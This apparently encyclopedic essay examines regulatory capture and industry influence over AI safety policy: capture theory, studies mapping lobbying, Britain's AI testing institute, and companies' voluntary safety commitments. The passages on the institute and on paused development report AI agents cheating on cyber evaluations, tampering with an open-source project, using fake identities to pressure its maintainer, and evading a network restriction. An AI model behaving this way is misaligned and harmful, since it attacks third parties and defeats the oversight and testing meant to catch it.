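# Regulatory capture and industry influence over AI safety policy

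## What regulatory capture is and how to tell whether it has happened

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers public policy, through identifiable means, so that the policy serves the industry at the public's expense. Economists, lawyers and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, drugs and banks. They now disagree about whether it applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Governments are writing their first rules for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

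Capture is a worry in AI because the developers have the models and data that a regulator needs, and employ most of the experts. AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, lists as favouring capture: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, many of whom work for companies with money at stake. Universities are a weak counterweight because, as *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out, academics often lack the computing power to study large models without a company's help. Until recently, the developers also did nearly all the testing of their own models for danger, which Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, likened in 2023 to companies marking their own homework.

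AI lobbying has grown quickly in the US. *Generative Influence*, an analysis of lobbying disclosures by the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025. That is about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and 168 percent more than three years earlier. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, so it measures how many people lobbied, not what they obtained.

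### How an industry comes to steer its regulator

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the theory its modern form in a 1971 article, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. In his account, producers have more reason to organise than consumers, because a handful of producers each stand to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while millions of consumers each lose a little and seldom notice. ProMarket (2021) traces this step to the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a compact group can act together more easily than a scattered one. The producers can then finance campaigns and offer politicians jobs when they leave office.

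Stigler was writing about regulation that industries wanted. One of his examples was occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade. The same logic underlies the argument that large AI companies gain from safety laws that smaller rivals can barely afford to obey. But his general rule was too sweeping. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

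Capture can also weaken regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms make rules or enforcement weaker than would serve the public interest. They write that most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this kind, which has little in common with the barriers to entry that worried Stigler. Their examples include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal bank regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised. This is known as preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

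Companies can capture a regulator through information as well as through money and jobs. Wendy Wagner, a US legal scholar, wrote about information capture in 2010, and her work is most closely associated with the tactic of sending an agency more material than its staff can assess, which reduces scrutiny. The term now covers the wider problem of a regulator depending on facts and analysis that only the regulated industry can supply. In AI, a shortage of information seems to matter more than an excess. When Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts, the withholding or selective release of information came up in nine interviews and information overload in one. One expert gave the example of GPT-4, released in 2023, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models.

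Before any rule exists, an industry can also influence which problems policymakers consider (agenda-setting). An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that heavy attention to generated text and images lets police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed. Companies can also propose how to measure safety, and a regulator who adopts a company's measure accepts part of the company's view of the problem.

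James Kwak, who studied financial regulation, described a subtler route that he called cultural capture. Officials are more willing to adopt a position when it comes from people they identify with, people in their social circle, or people of higher standing. Nobody has to offer anything, and the official may not notice the effect. Wei and colleagues heard something similar about AI, that some elected officials want to be near "the cool tech CEO". But none of their interviewees suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance.

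The revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that regulate it, can contribute to several of these channels at once. Former officials sell their knowledge of the rules and their contacts. Officials who hope for such a job have a reason not to offend a future employer, and recruits from industry may bring its assumptions into government. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in AI. Some saw no major problem, while another compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry. Companies can also pay for technical posts in government that have no public funding, and a former congressional staffer thought that additional technical expertise made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That effect is a loss only if the extreme proposals were good.

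Excluding companies would not solve the problem, because regulators need to know what a model can do, how its developer tested it and which safeguards work, and much of that knowledge exists only inside the companies. Without it, officials may write a rule that requires a test nobody can run or that misses the danger altogether. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable" for this reason. But companies often mix advocacy with their help. The same former staffer recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave useful information along with points that suited the company. A committee can use such testimony safely if it can check what it hears, so Wei and colleagues rank technical expertise inside government high among their remedies, along with reporting duties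 that let regulators verify what companies tell them.

### Four conditions

Influence is therefore not enough to establish capture. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They ask anyone who alleges it to offer an account of the public interest that others could refute, to show that policy shifted away from it, and to show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Those standards come down to four conditions:

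1. The industry wanted a particular outcome.
2. It used identifiable means to get that outcome.
3. Policy moved that way, at least partly because of those means.
4. The result served the industry at the public's expense.

A company can lobby for a weaker law and get one without having captured the legislature. Suppose a state bill would require yearly safety inspections of every AI model on sale in the state. One developer opposes the bill, and its lobbyists meet the committee chair six times to ask for a weaker one. The law that passes covers only the ten largest models. But the state may have had money for only four inspectors, and the chair may have settled on the narrower version before the lobbyists first called, in which case the meetings changed nothing. The narrower law might also protect people better, if four inspectors can examine ten models properly but not five hundred. To show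 capture, a critic would need something like a draft that changed after the meetings to include the company's own wording, and a reason to think that the exempt models were dangerous.

Each condition is hard to establish. Companies do not always say what they want. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. It is even harder to show that a policy came at the public's expense, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. The experts in that study named 14 distinct goals, including innovation, privacy, competitiveness and preventing harm. People may therefore disagree about whether a rule that sacrifices one goal for another is capture or a sensible compromise. Carpenter and Moss require anyone alleging capture to state and defend a definition of the public interest, rather than choosing one themselves.

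Carpenter and Moss set a strict standard in response to decades of careless accusations of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney said the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further toward the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer expected this to happen.

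Other writers infer capture from who benefits. The economist Roger Noll warned that almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for beneficiaries with lobbyists will nearly always succeed. A suspicious sequence of events is also weak evidence. Carpenter and Moss cite a member of the US telecommunications regulator who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a company the agency regulated. They find capture plausible in this case but say that plausibility is far from proof. Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who warn of capture in AI when the warning supports their own position.

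Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, but even there they say proof that industry pressure changed the policy is elusive. They accept that their standard may miss real cases. It probably misses cultural capture most often, since a change in the intellectual climate counts only if firms deliberately worked to bring it about, and evidence of that seldom becomes public. Failure to establish capture therefore does not show that none occurred.

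Capture comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public still gains compared with having none. The test is the effect on the public rather than the regulator's motive, so even a rule that officials wrote purely to please an industry may count as weakly captured. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter think that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from some undue influence, and suspect that strong capture is far less common. Critics who allege capture often go straight to demanding deregulation, but weak capture is a reason to repair a rule. If firms have already gutted a rule, repealing it may give them the rest of what they wanted.

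Groups other than industries can also capture a regulator, and the same four conditions apply to them. Carpenter and Moss use "industry" as shorthand and note that a labour union or an activist group might value a good such as safety more than the public does, and bend a rule to match. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the point to groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry, any of which could try to sway a central AI regulator.

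### What interviews and news reports can establish

Two studies have tried to map industry influence over AI policy. In one, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, including one with a group, in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees came from Congress, universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States, with a few in Europe. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked whether anything was missing and which channels mattered most in AI policy at the time.

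| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, measures and approaches policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and think tanks that policymakers listen to | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
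| Status | Trading on the prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists or paying for coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and other favours | 4 |
| Revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, capture of private regulators such as auditors, public relations | Hiring across the divide, shared identity or acquaintance, pressure on outside checkers, appeals to the public | 3 to 6 each |
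| Procedural obstruction | Stalling a process, for example in a standards committee | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with material | 1 |

Wei and colleagues set aside one further channel, private threats, as less relevant to the United States.

The experts interviewed most often feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI already reflected capture, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that companies have captured that policy.

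These counts record how often informed people thought a channel important, not how well it works. Agenda-setting may have come first because it is powerful, or because people who work in policy debates are well placed to see it. The table of channels may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random. They approached nobody who worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose models, which avoided one bias but left out the people who know what the companies were trying to achieve. The interviews are also more than two years old. No government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was then enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about how companies behave once such rules are enforced.

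*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (which includes the revolving door), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The researchers applied the list to 100 news articles. They chose 25 at random from a collection they had built of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between late 2023 and early 2025, around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

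They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and none in 11 articles, all from Reuters. Attempts to shape public debate were most common, followed by disregarding existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law or interpreting it in contentious ways. In 49 articles they also found arguments justifying the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation. The revolving door appeared in ten cases, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France.

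The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 percent. The coding also required a good deal of judgement. Two people read each of 100 articles separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, agreed on some but not all in 44, and agreed on none in 35. They then discussed their differences, and the final figures leave out any labels they still could not agree on. Some of the mechanisms are also not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. For example, a company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule but does not thereby influence the people who write it.

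Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they write in their conclusion that their findings show the breadth and depth of regulatory capture. The University of Edinburgh's news item about the work, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, opens with the unqualified claim that AI companies influence policy using techniques like those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The study's coding supports the claim about techniques but cannot show that they worked, because an article that reports a private meeting counts as an instance whether or not any policy changed afterwards.

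Interviews have the same gap. An expert who watched companies lobby and then watched a bill shrink has not seen what the legislature would have done without the lobbying. News reports are also biased, because reporters write about quarrels and leaks and may never cover influence that meets no resistance. Better evidence of causation comes from comparing successive drafts of a rule with dated company submissions, from testimony by the officials who made the changes, and from comparisons with similar rules that the industry did not try to influence.

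## Britain's AI institute and the promise that companies would not mark their own homework

On 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would set up a government institute to test frontier AI. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave two reasons not to rely on companies to test their own models. Developers have an incentive to hurry because they are competing to build the best models quickest, and only governments can properly assess risks to national security. The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, explains that national security tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, officials with secret information about chemical weapons can judge whether a model's answers would help somebody build such a weapon, but they cannot freely share that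 information with a company.

Sunak decided against early legislation, however. He said his government would always presume in favour of innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Britain would first build the expertise to evaluate models, starting from a taskforce with £100 million of public money. His government's white paper of March 2023 had already taken a light approach, leaving AI to each sector's existing regulators.

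More expertise in government would help officials judge national security risks, but it would not remove the incentive to hurry unless the government also had some power over the companies.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park, leaders representing ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with leaders from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Britain, as chair, summarised the session in *Safety Testing* (2023). According to the summary, participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations take place before and after release, while developers kept the responsibility for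 devising and conducting safety tests.

The summary was not binding. It set no deadline for companies to hand over a model, no minimum time for testing and no penalty for refusing. It also left open what should happen if a model did badly.

Ministers described the agreement in firmer terms. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called it a "historic agreement" to test models before and after their release. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs at a hearing that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to the UK Parliament transcript. She also told them not to expect an AI bill in that session. UKTN reported in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

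Some companies may have promised more outside the session. *Safety first?*, an article by the think tank the Ada Lovelace Institute, refers to a voluntary commitment that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made before the summit to give Britain's AI institute pre-release access to their latest models. A company that later withheld a model might have broken that commitment, but not any specific term of the Bletchley summary.

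The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* carried endorsements of the arrangement from leaders of seven of the companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the seven asked for a legal duty to submit models. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned in his own statement for the summit that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

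### Getting access to the models

The institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. Two months later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release access, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. The institute's first technical results, published in May, covered five models that were already publicly available.

MPs responded to the Politico report in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). They thought the reported lack of access, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission. They asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, summarise its findings, and state whether any developer had refused to make changes. They also wanted ministers to name any company that had denied access and publish its reasons. Computer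 Weekly asked the technology department whether the institute had tested all the promised models but got no response, according to its article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

After a general election, the new Labour government replied in January 2025. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government said that the institute was working with several developers, but that ministers could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. The MPs' questions about refusals therefore went largely unanswered.

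Access had improved by then. In November and December 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, both tested before release. On 14 February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

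The AI Security Institute's 2026 publications include results that developers would probably have preferred not to see. In July its researchers reported that models cheated in every one of its evaluations of cyber capability. In September they found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The institute also tested Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. These findings are evidence against the idea that the institute merely endorses its partners' products, but they cannot settle the matter because outsiders do not know what it chose not to publish.

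Government testing also carries risks. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during the institute's routine tests. The agents had also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The institute disclosed the incident and in October described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

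### Who decides what gets tested and released

The institute chooses which models it would like to test by considering how widely people will be able to use each one and how likely it is to have harmful capabilities, which it estimates from factors such as the computing power used in training. But it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, so the developer controls when the testers start and how long they have before the launch.

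It is less clear what the institute will publish. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their newest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models the institute tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow. The minister did not explain who decides if a company and the institute disagree about what is sensitive. The secrecy is also uneven, since the institute had announced two months earlier that it had tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

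The company alone decides whether to release a system. The institute said at its founding that it was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions.

The institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to offer a version to the public, with safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past such safeguards whatever the request. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed this. But the institute was unable to verify the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model in April 2026.

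Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He did not claim it was dangerous. The repaired safeguards might have been sound, and OpenAI could also monitor users and ban suspicious accounts. He objected that a private company was grading its own homework two and a half years after Sunak had promised to end the practice. Anthropic had chosen not to release its comparable model, Mythos, to the public, but Hashim pointed out that nothing would have stopped it from doing what OpenAI did.

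### The American institute

Hashim's criticism also covered the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI was designated for its official role under the direction of the commerce secretary. It gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers.

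In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two agreements, which were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. They were voluntary and carried no penalties. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* notes that Altman welcomed OpenAI's deal and said it was important that this happen at the national level. TechRepublic took the remark as a dig at a California bill that did carry penalties and was awaiting the governor's signature. OpenAI had written to lawmakers with concerns about the bill. A company can thus use a voluntary agreement to argue against a compulsory one, whatever the voluntary agreement's value for safety.

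Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated its earlier deals to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. American testing therefore depends on the administration in power as well as on the companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than anything in Britain by using a Cold War law to require developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentions reports that his administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, which would give officials a say before release. Neither institute has had that power.

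### The law that Labour promised

Labour, then in opposition, responded to the Bletchley summit by promising to make companies submit new models for independent safety tests before release. In February 2024, Sunak's government said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems, because voluntary measures would probably not be enough to address the risk.

Labour won the July 2024 election. In January 2025 the new government replied to the MPs, accepting that Britain needed AI legislation. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records a promise to consult on binding rules "shortly". In a statement on AI cyber-security of 3 February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government again promised binding requirements on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems.

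However, the plan for the institute itself had become milder. Ministers said they would put it on a statutory footing to strengthen its role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to the law firm Wiggin. Even with that footing, the institute could still depend on companies to give it access.

Neither law has been passed. The government's 7 September 2026 update on its AI work listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator.

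The delay benefits developers that want to avoid compulsory tests, but that alone does not show capture. Lobbying might explain it, but so might a wish to attract investment or stay close to Washington, and the dates of the promises don't show which explanation is right. The companies also didn't need to talk Sunak out of regulating at Bletchley, because his government had adopted its light approach months earlier.

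### Staff, and Sunak's later posts

The institute needed people who understood frontier models, and it recruited many of them from the developers. The MPs praised the resulting team. But *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee report, had already urged the government to guard against regulatory capture through stronger governance and transparency in both the technology department and the institute.

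In October 2025, fifteen months after Sunak left office, it emerged that he had taken advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic, both of which had taken part in the Bletchley session. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the watchdog that then vetted former ministers' jobs, told him not to use privileged information from his time in government, not to advise either company on bids for UK government contracts, and not to lobby the government on their behalf until July 2026, two years after he left office. The committee could publish its advice but had no power to punish a breach.

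The posts show that two companies with a strong interest in AI policy wanted a former prime minister's advice, but not that he made policy in 2023 with a job in mind. Evidence of that, such as discussions with either company about future work, would have to come from his time in office. The posts may encourage serving ministers to hope for similar jobs, and the watchdog's conditions do little to prevent this because they apply only after a minister leaves.

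### Whether testing without legal powers is enough

Sunak's institute has largely met his concern about national security. Britain has testers inside government who can run attack simulations on some of the newest models, sometimes before release, and has published a good deal of what they found.

His concern about haste remains, because a company racing a competitor can still launch before the testers are satisfied. The institute exerts influence mainly through publicity, which may embarrass a developer into fixing a fault or persuade ministers to act. That works only when the institute has had access and publishes its findings.

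There is a reasonable case for keeping the arrangement voluntary. Companies may share early versions and staff time more freely with a partner than with a regulator, and officials who approved a release would share the blame if it went wrong. Sunak argued in 2023 that nobody understood the technology well enough to legislate, but that argument is weaker now, after more than two years of government evaluations.

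Parliament could give the institute a legal right, short of a veto, to test the version that a company intends to release, with its safeguards in place, for a fixed period before launch. With that right, the institute might have been able to check OpenAI's repair to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI would still have decided whether to release it. A power to delay launches would more directly address the incentive to hurry, but it would also give companies a much stronger reason to try to influence the institute.

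## The safety promises AI companies made and graded themselves, 2023 to 2026

While Britain's institute was asking for access to models, developers were making public promises about how they would test and protect those models. No law required companies to keep these voluntary commitments, and in most cases each company decided for itself whether it had kept them.

### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

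In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangers. They also promised to share safety information with governments and each other, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect their model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a trained model). The remaining commitments were to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each model could and could not do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

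The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company could release a model as capable as GPT-4 without breaking any commitment. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The companies may have hoped that their promises would hold off binding rules, but three months after the first commitments, Biden issued a binding executive order on test results. President Trump later revoked the order, which ended the legal duty but left the commitments in place.

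In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed the one at Bletchley Park, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. As written, this promise was much stronger than anything in the White House text, but each company set its own limits.

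### How a safety framework works

The developer first lists the severe harms it worries about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. The developer then tests each new model for the capabilities that could lead to those harms and compares the results with a danger threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, the framework requires the company to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

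Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a biology student make a dangerous virus. Its staff design the test, run it, and decide whether the result counts as crossing the threshold. If it does, other staff build a filter and test whether users can get past it. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model. Outside experts may advise at any stage, but the company usually chooses them and can ignore their advice.

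The companies' promises are often least clear about the final decision to release a model. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its reviewers urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

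### How well the companies kept their promises

The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. For example, the promise on risks to society became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. Two researchers each answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

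The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits the individual scores it reports. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

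These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company that protects its weights well has a good reason not to describe how. High scores can also mislead: fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Meta's work with two child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

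The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises their products. Judging a promise's effect would require knowing what the company would have done without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they did to meet each part and whether the promise changed their behaviour.

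The Future of Life Institute's index is more demanding because it grades how good a company's safety practices are, rather than whether the company did what it had promised. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The two studies put the leading American developers in a similar order but give very different impressions of how well they are doing:

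| Company | White House promises, score to end of 2024 | Index, overall grade | Index, safety framework | Index, existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | C | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | F |

A company can do most of what it promised and still have poor safety practices if it promised too little. But the low grades also reflect the reviewers' views about how much safety is enough. Some reviewers campaign for stricter controls on AI, including Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer decided how to weigh different kinds of evidence, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The survey added information that companies had not published, but the companies reported it themselves.

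The index also provides a rough check on the Seoul promise. Z.ai, which signed it under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had no published safety framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The reviewers told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with specific regulatory obligations in mind. The prospect of enforcement may have improved these documents more than the Seoul promise did, although companies might have revised them anyway.

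### Promises delayed, weakened and dropped

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, which reports a model's abilities and safety tests, until weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but people could already use the model and had no card to help them decide whether it was safe. The White House commitments required reports on significant public releases, and Google was in effect deciding for itself whether an experimental release counted.

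In April 2025, OpenAI publicly revised its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to make sure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

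Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This was probably the best-known pledge in any company's framework. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

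Anthropic's argument has some merit. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a company that pauses may protect nobody and may lose its influence over the industry. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, because companies are most tempted to cut corners then, and the new policy removes the pledge in that situation. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. And if every developer makes its safeguards depend on what its rivals do, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

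The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His reading of the new policies is harsh, since they still require tests and safeguards.

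When a government relies on companies' safety promises instead of rules, a company can reduce the public's protection by weakening its own framework, without having to persuade any official. This is not regulatory capture, because no government policy has changed.

Developers did sometimes stop work against their own commercial interests. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the highest cyber threshold in its framework, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet stronger controls. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent, an AI model that can carry out tasks by itself, got around a network restriction. The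 Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence that safety promises are more than publicity, since delays are expensive for companies in a race. The first followed from a threshold in OpenAI's framework. However, several came after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, when the companies were under heavy public pressure. OpenAI also kept the decision about when to resume for itself, saying it would do so once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

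### When OpenAI told Australia

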